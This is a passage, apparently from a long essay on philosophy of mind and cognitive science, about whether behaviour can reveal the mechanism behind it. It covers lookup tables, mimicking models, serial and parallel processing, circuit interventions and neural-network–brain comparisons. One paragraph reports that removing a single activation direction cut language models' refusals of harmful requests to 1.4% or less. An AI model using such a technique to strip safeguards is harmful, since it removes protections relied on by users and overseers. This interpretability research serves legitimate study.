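The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. A crude table of every 1,000-character string over 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation) would have 30^1000 entries, or about 10^1477. Most of these strings are gibberish, so Block based his estimate on meaningful sentences. He assumed 10^15 such sentences of 20 words each and 100 sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He knew that this was more than the number of particles in the universe.

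The programmers could save space by storing a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. The number of branches would then depend only on the judge's 50 sentences, but by Block's figures there would still be 10^750.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a conversation such a machine could handle. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, so that an unlikely string of words counts for very little. That comes to 16.7 bits a second, which means that the number of conversations to store grows about 100,000-fold with every second of talk. If each conversation takes up at least one bit of storage, the longest test the machine can pass is

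t = log₂(storage in bits) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber allowed the machine a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^−35 metres across. The store would hold about 5 × 10^183 bits, and the machine would run out of replies after 37 seconds. If the universe had ten times the radius, the machine would last only 0.6 seconds longer.

A store that large would also be useless, because a signal would take billions of years to reach the right entry and return. Accounting for signal time lowers the limit to 27 seconds, however large the universe is. The limit falls to 18 seconds if the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests. In a blog post about the result, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber stresses that he assumes nothing beyond the laws of physics.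 By the same formula, a one-terabyte drive could cover about two and a half seconds of talk, or eight or nine words.

Block had anticipated the objection that his machine could not be built. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition, whether or not anyone could build it. Shieber's calculation therefore doesn't undermine Block's conceptual point that sensible replies don't guarantee, as a matter of meaning, that any particular kind of process produced them.

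In practice, when a language model has conversed sensibly for an hour about subjects the judge chose, one can infer that it doesn't contain a list of whole conversations. It must construct its replies from something vastly smaller than such a list, so it must compute them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence wanted to build this into the definition of intelligence, by requiring that an intelligent system avoid exponential growth in the work it has to do. Block pointed out that they were conceding his argument, because this requirement is a condition on the process.

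However, knowing that a system computes its replies tells us little about how it does so. It could combine stored fragments with simple tricks. Block discusses a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. It responded to any mention of a father with a question about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A machine that only had to do as well as a bored or distracted person might need only some trees of stored replies and more tricks of this kind. Block also describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and types whatever that person would have typed. It avoids the combinatorial explosion of a lookup table, but he thinks it isn't intelligent either. His verdict is harder to accept here than for the lookup table, because a simulation this detailed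 would reproduce each step of the person's thinking as well as the answers.

### Offsetting one difference with another

The lookup table is physically impossible, but psychologists usually have to choose between mechanisms that a brain could have. John Anderson, who later proposed rational analysis, argued in 1978 that behaviour is often not enough to decide between them.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, addressed a dispute about what happens when people picture something. Some psychologists held that the mind stores visual information in a form much like a picture. Others, including Anderson in earlier work, held that it stores propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false and don't depend on any particular wording. In this paper, he argued that nobody can test a claim about a representation without also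 saying what process works on it, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

The general recipe is short. Let P be a process that works on representation A, and let f be a translation from A into another representation, B, that loses no information. Then define a process on B as

P′ = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹,

which means translating back into A, applying P, and translating the result into B again. Suppose a machine stores numbers as Roman numerals and has to add XXVII and XXXV. It can translate them into 27 and 35, add those by carrying digits, and translate 62 into LXII. Every state of the Roman machine has a counterpart in the decimal one, and the two always agree. If each combined step also takes as long as the original step, even their response times agree.

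Anderson showed how this protects the picture theory of mental images, which its critics thought they had refuted. One criticism was that mental images behave as though already interpreted. You can call up an image of your living room directly from the words "my living room", while a plain stack of pictures would have to be searched one by one. Anderson described a deliberately crude model made of grids of coloured dots linked to strings of words. For a chess position, one grid might carry the label "Knight attacks king". The labels lead straight to the right picture, so the evidence counts only against pictures without labels.

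He allowed that parsimony and efficiency might help show whether people have separate codes for visual and verbal information or a single abstract code, though Sternberg's memory experiment is a reason to be careful about arguing from efficiency. He also made an exception for decisive physiological data, which psychologists in 1978 had little prospect of obtaining.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem didn't support his conclusions. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the rival theories. The recipe above relies on this assumption when it uses f⁻¹. But the proposition that a cup is on a table fits countless grids of dots, with the cup in different places and different colours, so nobody could work out the original grid from it. A defender of propositions could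 restore the translation by adding a statement about the colour of every dot, but the revised theory would then contain everything in the picture and would no longer be the abstract theory the defender started with.

Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that a theory must specify both a representation and a process, and that in principle one can adjust either to suit the other. He denied that the resulting theories would be equally good. They might make the same predictions in a limited setting, but the adjusted process may need as much explaining as the behaviour did. For instance, a theory that relies on a "mind's eye" to inspect mental pictures seems to work only because we already know what someone with eyes would see. Pylyshyn also argued that theories lose generality when theorists make these adjustments freely.

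The Roman machine illustrates his point. Its translation step reads seven symbols for XXXVIII and one for L, so unless translation takes no time, the machine should be slower with 38 than with 50. We would not expect this difference in a decimal machine. Anderson's recipe therefore hides the difference between the machines only if the theorist may treat each combined step as a single operation of any speed. Pylyshyn rules this out by requiring a fixed set of basic operations, which he calls the functional architecture. But psychologists also have to discover that architecture, mostly from behaviour, so his answer only reduces the problem.

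### One at a time or both at once

Response times can also fail to distinguish two mechanisms. A system that has to check two items can do so one after the other, which psychologists call serial processing, or at the same time, which they call parallel processing. In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend proved that response times may not reveal which kind of processing a system uses.

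Suppose someone has to check two letters on a screen. In the parallel process, both checks start together and run independently. Each has a constant rate, which means that it is equally likely to finish in any given instant however long it has already been running. Call the rates v₁ and v₂. The probability density for finishing item 1 at time t₁ and item 2 at a later time t₂ is

v₁e^(−v₁t₁) × v₂e^(−v₂t₂).

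Now take a serial process that follows these rules:

- It starts with item 1 with probability v₁/(v₁ + v₂), and otherwise with item 2.
- It finishes whichever item it starts with at the rate v₁ + v₂.
- It then finishes the other item at that item's own rate.

For this process to finish item 1 at t₁ and item 2 at t₂, it has to choose item 1, finish it at t₁, and spend a further t₂ − t₁ on item 2. The density is

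v₁/(v₁ + v₂) × (v₁ + v₂)e^(−(v₁ + v₂)t₁) × v₂e^(−v₂(t₂ − t₁)).

The factor v₁ + v₂ cancels, and in the exponents −v₂t₁ cancels against +v₂t₁, leaving v₁v₂e^(−v₁t₁ − v₂t₂), the same expression as for the parallel process. The same holds when item 2 finishes first, with the labels exchanged. So the two processes produce the same distribution of finishing orders and times, including how the times vary together, and no number of further trials would distinguish them. With rates of 2 and 1 per second, for example, each process takes an average of 1.17 seconds to finish both items.

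The parallel process can match the timing of a serial one because each check finishes at a constant rate, so the time already spent on a letter doesn't affect how much longer it will take. When the first letter is done, the parallel process has already been working on the other, but the remaining time has the same distribution as if it had just started.

A similar argument applies to Sternberg's memory experiment, in which people took longer to search longer lists. Suppose a parallel process has a fixed total rate V, which it shares equally among the digits it hasn't finished checking. Each time it finishes one, the remaining digits get a larger share, so the average time to the next completion stays at 1/V. A list of three digits then takes 3/V on average, and a list of six takes 6/V. A serial scan that spends 1/V on each digit predicts the same linear increase in search time.

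The mimicry has limits even if the experiment stays the same. If a serial process is slower when it starts with item 1 than when it starts with item 2, the time of the first completion depends on which item finishes first. In a parallel race where each item is processed at a constant rate, that time doesn't depend on which item wins, so no such race could copy this serial process.

### Experiments that break the tie

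In 1995, Townsend and Georges Nozawa described a way to distinguish serial from parallel processes. The experimenter independently makes each of two items easy or hard, which gives four combinations, and looks at how the two delays add up.

Suppose that dimming a letter halves the rate at which people check it, from 2 per second to 1, and that they respond once they have checked both letters.

| Letters | Parallel, mean time | Serial, mean time |
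|---|---|---|
| Both bright | 0.75 s | 1.00 s |
| One dim | 1.17 s | 1.50 s |
| Both dim | 1.50 s | 2.00 s |

In the serial process each dim letter adds half a second, whatever the other letter is like. In the parallel process the first dim letter adds 0.42 seconds and the second only 0.33, because the two delays partly overlap. Researchers measure this with an interaction contrast:

(both dim) − (only the first dim) − (only the second dim) + (both bright).

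The contrast is zero for the serial process and −0.08 seconds for the parallel one. If people could respond as soon as they had checked either letter, the contrast would be +0.08 seconds for the parallel process and still zero for the serial one. Townsend and Nozawa extended the method from averages to whole distributions of response times, which also helps researchers tell whether a serial process stops early or checks everything.

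Townsend's serial mimic seems to make this impossible, because it matches the parallel process for any pair of rates and so produces the parallel figures in all four conditions. But it does this by finishing its first item at the rate v₁ + v₂, so dimming the second letter slows its work on the first before it has started on the second. Experimenters exclude such a process by assuming that dimming a letter affects only the checking of that letter. This is plausible for two separate letters on a screen, but it is an assumption about the mechanism, and someone who rejects it can still explain the results with the serial mimic.

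When two explanations of a process predict the same answers, psychologists can choose between them by measuring something else, such as response time, if they assume something about how that measurement relates to the process. Response time is less useful for language models, because a standard model passes every token through the same number of layers and so spends about as long on a hard token as on an easy one. Models that write out their reasoning write more for some questions than for others, but Richardson and colleagues cite evidence that the written steps are a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind the answer. However, researchers who have a network's weights can change its internal states as well as record them.

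### Two networks with identical outputs

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how useful such access is, starting with two tiny networks that they could analyse exactly.

The first network is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. It has four units that are either on or off, and each takes input from the other three. A unit should turn on when an odd number of those three are on, and it follows this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The second network is a feed-forward chain, meaning signals travel in only one direction. Its first unit is equally likely to be on or off, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time.

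An experimenter sets the first unit in either network and reads an output unit two updates later. In the recurrent network, the starting states of the other three units each affect the output twice and cancel out, which leaves only the input and some noise. In the chain, the input passes through two unreliable copies. The researchers chose the reliabilities so that the output equals the input on 57.8% of trials in both networks, whatever state the other units start in. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output two updates later gets no evidence about which network it is, even after a million trials.

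An experimenter can, however, tell the networks apart by recording their internal units. After one update, the second unit in the chain is a noisy copy of the input, while the second unit in the recurrent network also depends on the third and fourth units. Even with a sensor that gives a false reading 10% of the time, an experimenter who records one internal unit can expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

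The match also depends on when the experimenter reads the output. After one update or three, the networks' corresponding outputs differ, so an observer who waited longer could tell them apart without looking inside. But He and colleagues also prove that for any recurrent network of this type and any delay chosen in advance, some feed-forward network has the same input–output behaviour at that delay. If the original has n units and the delay is T updates, the copy needs n(T + 1) units, so copying a four-unit network at a delay of 100 updates would take 404 units. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but this copy grows only linearly with the delay, so the laws of physics don't rule it out.

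The two networks differ in integrated information, and this is the difference He and colleagues wanted to detect. Roughly, integrated information measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states disappears when one cuts the system into parts in the least damaging way. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Integrated information theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but He and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether the theory counts as science. They use the quantity as a hard test for a theory of measurement. A reader who thinks it has nothing to do with consciousness can still accept that only one network contains a loop, and that one can't tell which from their outputs at that delay.

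### The price of a claim about mechanism

He and colleagues measure what an experiment can establish with what they call the information distance, D*. Take a claim about a network, such as that its integrated information is above some value. The claim is false for some possible mechanisms, and D* measures how easily the experiment can tell the real mechanism from the most similar one of those:

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

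θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each a is a type of trial the experimenter can run, such as setting one unit and recording another, and wₐ is the share of trials of that type. Pₐ(θ) gives the probability of each possible result. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one trial provides for θ over θ′, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable θ makes the result. The experimenter picks the most informative mix of trials, and the formula then uses the θ′ that is hardest to exclude.

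To establish the claim with at most a probability α of asserting it falsely, an experiment needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3. If D* is zero, no amount of data will do, and this is the position of someone who sees only the outputs of the two small networks at the shared delay. The chain makes the claim of a loop false and yet predicts exactly the same results. Recording one internal unit provides about 0.18 units of evidence per trial, and 3 divided by 0.18 gives the 17 trials.

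The figure of 17 is low because the experimenter already knows that the network is one of two fully specified candidates. Real investigators seldom know this much. In another four-unit network, where only the reliabilities of the units were unknown, He and colleagues needed a median of about 39,000 recorded updates to certify that integrated information was above 1.004 bits.

Looking inside a system can also fail to reveal its process if some parts go unrecorded. When the researchers recorded three of the four units after a single update, networks whose integrated information ranged from 0 to 1.13 bits produced identical data. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have helped, but recording the missing unit or intervening on it would have. Anyone who records a few hundred of a brain's neurons faces the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

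### The same accuracy with different circuits

The networks with identical outputs were built to be hard to tell apart. To test whether the same thing happens without deliberate design, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks on the same task. Each network received six digits, each 0 or 1, and after each digit had to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 such sequences, so an untested input like the sixth one in Flanagan's example is not a concern on this task.

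The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer, which they call the circuit. They used interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's internal state with the state that another input produces. For example, a network reads 101, which has an even number of 1s. The researchers swap in the states that some of its units have after reading 100, where the number is odd, and let it continue with 010. If those units carry the running count, the network should answer "even", as it would for 100010, instead of "odd", as it would for 101010. A set of units counted as a circuit if the swap had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time.

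The networks all had six internal units and perfect accuracy, but they differed in how many of those units they used for the task. The smallest circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in one.

This shows less about algorithms than about implementation. All 30 networks may track whether they have read an odd or even number of 1s, with some spreading that record over more units than others. At a coarse grain, they would then be running the same algorithm. Counting units can't settle whether they are, and the count also depends on where the researchers set the threshold.

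Language models gave similar results. He and colleagues tested the original GPT-2 and five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in the random numbers training started from. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. All six chose correctly about 99% of the time or more. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current position. GPT-2 needed three of its 144 heads to pass the 90% threshold, and each of the other five needed two.

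GPT-2 clearly differs from the other five models, because its best pair of heads succeeded only 47% of the time. The other five differ less from each other. Their best pairs succeeded between 90.5% and 97.5% of the time, so with a threshold of 95%, two of the five need a third head. One of them went from needing two heads to needing three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy barely changed.

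The number of interventions needed to certify a claim depends on how far the success rate is from the threshold. For the model whose best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, D* is about 0.043, so certifying that two heads are enough takes at least 70 interventions on average. The researchers' method took a median of 391. GPT-2's best set of three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, only just above the threshold, and certifying it took about 94,000 interventions. Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

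He and colleagues then tested seven more recent models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, stating each claim and its expected cost in advance. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. Three models from one family could name the capitals of countries almost perfectly, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to do this, while the smaller and larger models each needed three.

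Five of the seven models refused most harmful requests, at rates from 65% to 91%. In each of the five, the researchers cut refusals to 1.4% or less by removing a single direction from the internal activations, which means cancelling one particular pattern across many units. Refusal rates alone couldn't have revealed this similarity. The researchers had to intervene to find it, as they did to find that the models used different numbers of heads for simple tasks.

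All of these tasks are easy for the networks that perform them. A network can keep track of odd and even over six digits in many different ways, and harder tasks may allow fewer.

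## The case that hard tasks force similar solutions

Addition shows how a harder task can leave less choice of method. Carrying digits, counting up and consulting a stored table all work for two-digit sums. For 20-digit numbers, a table for every pair would need about 10^40 entries and counting up would take at least 10^19 counts, but carrying digits takes only 20 columns. Anyone who reliably gets these sums right within a few minutes is probably doing something like carrying digits. If a person and a machine both get them right in that time, their agreement is some evidence that they use similar procedures.

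Some philosophers and neuroscientists argue that few processes can accomplish a very hard task, so two systems that both succeed at it probably have a lot in common internally.

### The contravariance principle

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021; journal version 2024), Cao and Yamins call this idea the contravariance principle, because the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They imagine giving an artificial network one of two tasks, either distinguishing two simple shapes on a plain grey background or sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories. Many different networks could do the first, but far fewer could do the second. Monkeys and people recognize objects in cluttered scenes, so a network that passes the harder test is more likely to resemble their visual systems.

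Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore can't have more solutions than B, which they admit is a tautology. But the solutions in a smaller set aren't necessarily more alike. The 20-digit sums rule out the table and counting up, but still allow carrying in decimal, carrying in binary, or adding in blocks of three digits. These methods happen to be similar when described coarsely. On another task, the remaining methods might be as different from one another as the methods that failed. Cao and Yamins don't claim that any task has a unique solution, and they present the principle as a rule of thumb.

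Cao and Yamins also describe cases in which the method shouldn't work. A feature can be widespread because the animals inherited it and no alternative ever arose, and a network trained on the animals' task would then have no particular reason to develop it. Fins, by contrast, evolved separately in several groups of swimming animals, presumably because swimming favours that shape. A very large network also has room to solve a hard problem wastefully, so Cao and Yamins expect the method to work best with networks just big enough for the task.

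Cao and Yamins recommend that experimenters start with a realistic task, because a simplified one may have many solutions that look nothing like the brain's. Neuroscientists often do the reverse, studying a simplified task first and adding realism later.

### From matching layers to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, tried to make the principle precise by proving theorems about layered networks. In such a network, each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum and puts the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

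ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

Let z_A(x) be the list of sums that network A computes at some layer for the input x, and z_B(x) the list that network B computes. The two networks are weakly aligned at that layer if, for every input in the task,

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a,

where T is a fixed table of weights that loses no information and a is a fixed list of constants. Mathematicians call this an affine map. It allows each unit in B to be a blend of many units in A.

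Strong alignment requires each unit in A to have its own partner in B whose sum is always the same up to a fixed rescaling, though the units may be in a different order. Both kinds of alignment concern what happens inside the networks, so even weak alignment requires more than weak equivalence.

The first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they are strongly aligned at the earlier one, at least for the units used in the task. A unit counts as used if its sum crosses zero during the task and the next layer depends on its output.

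The proof relies on the bend that ReLU makes at zero. Suppose A has two units with sums p and q, and B has two units with sums p + q and p − q. B's sums are linear combinations of A's, so the networks are weakly aligned at this layer. Now keep q at 1 and let p rise from −2 to 2. After the ReLU step, A's first unit has a bend at p = 0, while B's units have bends at p = −1 and p = 1. Any weighted sum of B's outputs can bend only at −1 and 1, so it can't reproduce A's bend at 0. If A's next layer uses that bend, the two networks won't be weakly aligned there. They can be aligned at both layers only if their bends coincide, which requires their units to match.

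The number of units that must match depends on how hard the task is. Yamins and Nayebi define m(ε) as the smallest number of used units in a layer with which a network of the given design can keep its loss, a measure of its errors, down to ε. If A reaches that loss and its layer has d units, the share of them with a partner in B satisfies

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε)/d.

This follows because A must use at least m(ε) units, and each used unit has a partner.

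A small example is a network with one hidden layer of eight ReLU units that takes a single number as input and has to reproduce a zigzag graph with six corners. Each unit can supply one corner, so an exact solution needs six units, and m(0) = 6. If two networks solve the task exactly and are weakly aligned at the hidden and output layers, at least 6/8, or 75%, of their hidden units match. If an approximate answer with three corners suffices, the guaranteed match falls to 37.5%. With six corners and 80 hidden units, it is 7.5%. So a task is hard in the relevant sense only if it needs most of the layer's units.

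Real networks never align exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that allows for errors. The guarantee weakens as the misfit at the two layers grows, and how fast it weakens depends on a constant they haven't calculated for real networks.

### How alignment spreads to earlier layers

The first theorem does not explain why two networks would be weakly aligned at successive layers. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, had found this kind of alignment in practice. They trained several copies of an image network based on a model of mouse visual cortex, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training images. At every layer, the sums in one copy were close to a linear function of the sums in another. The nonlinear step then made the copies less alike, but the next layer's sums were similar again. Thobani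 and colleagues call this zippering.

Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem concerns how alignment spreads backwards from the last layer:

1. Suppose the two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, so B's final sums are an affine function of A's.
2. Each network computes its final sums from the nonlinear units one layer earlier. The same numbers can therefore be written in two ways, once with A's units and once with B's.
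3. If neither layer contains redundant units, two different sets of units almost never produce the same totals. So the units in that earlier layer must match.
4. Layers with matching units are also weakly aligned, so the argument applies again one layer further back.

"Almost never" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but weights picked at random would have zero probability of being among them.

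The condition in the third step, called minimality, is how the theorem avoids Anderson's argument about mental images. Extra layers in a network could make one representation pass for another, as in Anderson's argument, by changing the representation and then undoing the change, so that the output stays the same. Yamins and Nayebi prove that most arrangements of this kind are impossible in minimal networks, and that the rest belong to the thin set of exceptions. Such arrangements are still possible in any system that has room for the extra steps.

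This theorem also has a version with errors. If the misfit can grow by at most a factor L for each layer back, then k layers before the end the share of matching units is at least

1 − e²L^(2k) / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the misfit at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and d is the number of units. With invented values of e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100, the guarantee disappears quickly:

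| Layers before the end | Guaranteed share of matching units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | None |

The units might still match four layers back, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. A smaller L would extend the guarantee much further. Yamins and Nayebi haven't worked out L for real networks, so nobody can say yet how far back the guarantee reaches in a language model with dozens of layers.

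### Whether language models and brains meet the assumptions

The theorems have several conditions, and for language models and brains most of them are untested.

| Assumption | Large language models | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately | Broken in the simple form, though further proofs cover much of their design | Broken if taken literally, since neurons vary in type and fire in timed spikes |
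| The two systems have comparable layers or steps | Roughly met by models of similar design | Disputed, even for vision |
| Their final outputs match up to an affine map | Plausible for two models trained on the same text | Not shown for a brain and a network |
| The task is hard enough to need most of each layer's units | Not measured | Not measured |
| No layer has redundant units (needed for zippering) | Not measured | Not measured |
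| Learning doesn't lead to the exceptional weights (needed for zippering) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Small mismatches don't grow without limit from layer to layer (needed for zippering with errors) | Unknown | Unknown |

Language models break the first assumption because they are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi extend their proofs to transformers with ReLU or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. Units can match inside each layer's components, but the residual stream is only weakly aligned. They think an earlier study of image transformers found little sign of matching units because it examined the residual stream.

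Yamins and Nayebi also argue that large networks may be less wasteful than they seem. Language models have kept improving as developers made them bigger, which suggests that the added units are useful. This evidence is indirect, and they say that measuring how many units a task needs would require removing units or narrowing the layers. They speculate that natural selection favours minimal networks in brains because redundant activity uses energy.

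The second theorem assumes that the networks' outputs are weakly aligned at the last layer, which requires more than giving the same answers. Two image networks may put the right label first for every photograph and still score the other 999 labels so differently that the theorem wouldn't apply. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that good performance on a hard task is enough to force units to align. This is more plausible for networks that give every label its correct probability, because those probabilities largely determine the scores, whereas a person and a machine both saying "cat" is a much weaker constraint.

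### Predicting brain activity from network layers

Most of the evidence that networks and brains converge comes from vision. In monkeys and people, visual information passes through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream, from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Researchers train a network to categorize photographs without giving it brain data. They show the same images to the network and to an animal, and try to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the unit activations in one layer.

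Cao and Yamins report that networks trained in this way predicted the responses of neurons better than any earlier model in every area measured. Later layers gave the best predictions for IT, and middle layers for V4. Untrained networks, the wrong layers, and neurons from other brain areas all did worse. So did an idealized model that was given what each picture showed, which means the networks didn't succeed just by having the right answer. Cao and Yamins argue that such success would be close to a miracle if the networks and the brain shared nothing important.

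If hard tasks force solutions to converge, networks that perform better should also resemble brains more closely. Yamins and Nayebi cite this pattern in vision, hearing and language. They also cite a more direct test from 2025, in which Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks of varying difficulty. On harder tasks, networks that started from different random weights developed more similar patterns of activity over time, even though their weights became less similar. As the principle would suggest, the networks converged in their computation but not in their implementation.

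The brain results are less stable than they sound. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Its scores for IT came from only three monkeys, who saw two very similar sets of images. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 data, placing it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110. Bowers and colleagues also cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's brain-imaging study of people, in which early network layers resembled V1 but later layers didn't resemble later brain areas. For unfamiliar objects, no layer was a good match.

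Good predictions also have a less interesting explanation. Elmoznino and Bonner found that a network predicts neurons better when its activity varies along more independent dimensions. A weighted sum of that activity can fit more patterns of neural response, whether or not the network works like a brain. Yamins and Nayebi answer that this couldn't explain why successive layers match successive brain areas. That is a good answer if the layers do match the areas in order, but Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam did not find that they do.

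Thobani and colleagues address the worry that linear predictions are too easy by asking what kind of mapping is needed to predict one animal's brain activity from another's. A network should then have to pass as another animal under the same kind of mapping. In their simulated population, matching units one by one was too strict and missed real similarities between copies of the same layer, while a very flexible mapping blurred the differences between layers. The mapping that worked best undid the nonlinear step, applied a linear map and then redid the nonlinear step. The choice of mapping therefore affects whether a good prediction is evidence about the process that produced the activity.

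### Shared data and shared reality

Networks and brains might also converge because they learn from similar material. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) describe this rival explanation in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, although they favour another. Brains and image networks both receive natural images and recognize objects, and they may share design features. They could therefore form similar representations even if the task has many other solutions that a system with different experience would have found.

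Dittrich and Kinne's own theory is that systems with limited resources come to rely on patterns that hold in many conditions, because shortcuts that work in only some conditions require too many resources as the conditions vary. They propose a test that keeps a network's data and design the same but varies the changes it is exposed to in training, for instance by adding altered copies of the images. If the network's similarity to brains then varies by more than its accuracy can explain, this would count against the simpler explanation.

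The contravariance principle concerns two systems that solve the same task, but a person and a language model usually solve different ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is about systems trained on different tasks. They found that networks trained on images and those trained to predict text represent things more similarly than their data, design or training objectives would obviously explain. They suggest this happens because images and text are both products of the same reality, so networks that learn from either come to reflect its structure.

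Yamins and Nayebi point out that this similarity is much lower than the similarity between networks trained on the same task. They say the hypothesis so far rests mostly on experiments, without theorems like theirs. Even if the similarity is robust, the shared reality may not fully explain it, because it may come partly from both networks having learned from people. People wrote the text and had seen many of the things they described, so a language model could pick up human ways of grouping objects from their descriptions. An image network could pick them up from the labels people gave its training pictures.

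### Passing the tests with the wrong features

Bowers and colleagues object more generally to judging networks by how well they predict. They borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works quite differently. They want controlled experiments that change one feature of an image at a time to find out whether two systems share a process.

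In one set of experiments, Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs containing a small patch of pixels whose position gave away the category. They compared the network with a monkey's IT using representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently a system responds to each pair of images, then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ most in the other. When the researchers arranged the patches to mirror the distances between categories in the monkey's brain, the network scored as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though it was recognizing the pictures by their patches, which no monkey would do.

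This result shows that a network can get a high score through a very different process. It doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores in the same way, because the researchers placed the patches specifically to produce this result. Yamins and Nayebi show that features irrelevant to the task can distort this kind of analysis, and they prefer linear prediction. However, Bowers and colleagues report ongoing work in which linear predictions of monkey neurons also improved sharply when the images contained the patches.

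The controlled experiments suggest that many ordinary networks do rely on features that people don't:

- Geirhos and colleagues made a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant's skin. People go by the shape and see a cat. A network labelled it an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" wasn't among its top three answers.
- Baker and colleagues altered silhouettes of objects. Networks had more trouble when the outlines were jagged than when the parts were rearranged, while people showed the opposite pattern.
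- Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks new categories that differed in shape and in one other feature, such as the colour of a segment. People relied on shape. Networks relied on the other feature, even after training that had taught them to use shape.

Bowers and colleagues also doubt that the human visual system evolved to categorize images. Evolution modifies existing structures under many pressures, which is why people have injury-prone spines adapted from those of four-legged animals. If vision evolved for other purposes, a network trained to label photographs is solving a different problem, and the contravariance principle gives no reason to expect the same solution.

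### Replies to Bowers and colleagues

In *Let's move forward*, one of 29 commentaries published with the article, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) object that Bowers and colleagues criticize neural networks without offering a better model. They think a separate theory for each visual effect will never add up to a theory of vision, because the specially designed images in such experiments cover almost none of the images a person could see. They would rather turn the experiments into further tests on Brain-Score. This seems reasonable, but averaging over an experiment's conditions can hide the difference it was designed to reveal. Bowers and colleagues had complained that Brain-Score already includes a controlled study, by Geirhos and colleagues, and averages over its conditions.

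Golan and colleagues reply that a list of failures can't refute neural networks in general, since a network can in principle carry out any computation. They see networks as a language for stating hypotheses, and each failure as a reason to try a better one. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) likewise value networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once. But if networks can express any process, we can infer little about which process the brain uses from the fact that some network fits the brain, so the contravariance argument has to be about particular networks and what training forced them to do.

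*Thinking beyond the ventral stream* (2023) accepts that networks often fail to capture what psychologists have discovered about vision. It recommends tasks closer to the ones vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions. Defenders of contravariance could welcome this, because such tasks are more natural than labelling photographs and probably harder.

The strongest reply to this argument comes from Linsley and Serre (2023). *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* reports that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people is getting worse as networks become larger and more accurate. If better performance left fewer possible solutions, and the human one was among them, the mismatch should be shrinking. A defender can answer that larger networks have more room for unusual solutions, or that labelling photographs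 is no longer hard enough to constrain them. Either answer could be right, but it needs an independent measure of difficulty. Without one, defenders could blame any failure to converge on the task being too easy, much as defenders of rational analysis could blame any failure on some unmeasured human limit. The quantity m(ε) could serve as that measure if someone estimated it for real networks.

### Similar representations and different steps

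Even a reliable match between representations wouldn't mean that two systems use the same algorithm. The child who carries digits and the child who counts up both start with 27 and 35 in mind and end with 62. Someone who examined only those two moments would find a perfect match and miss the different steps in between.

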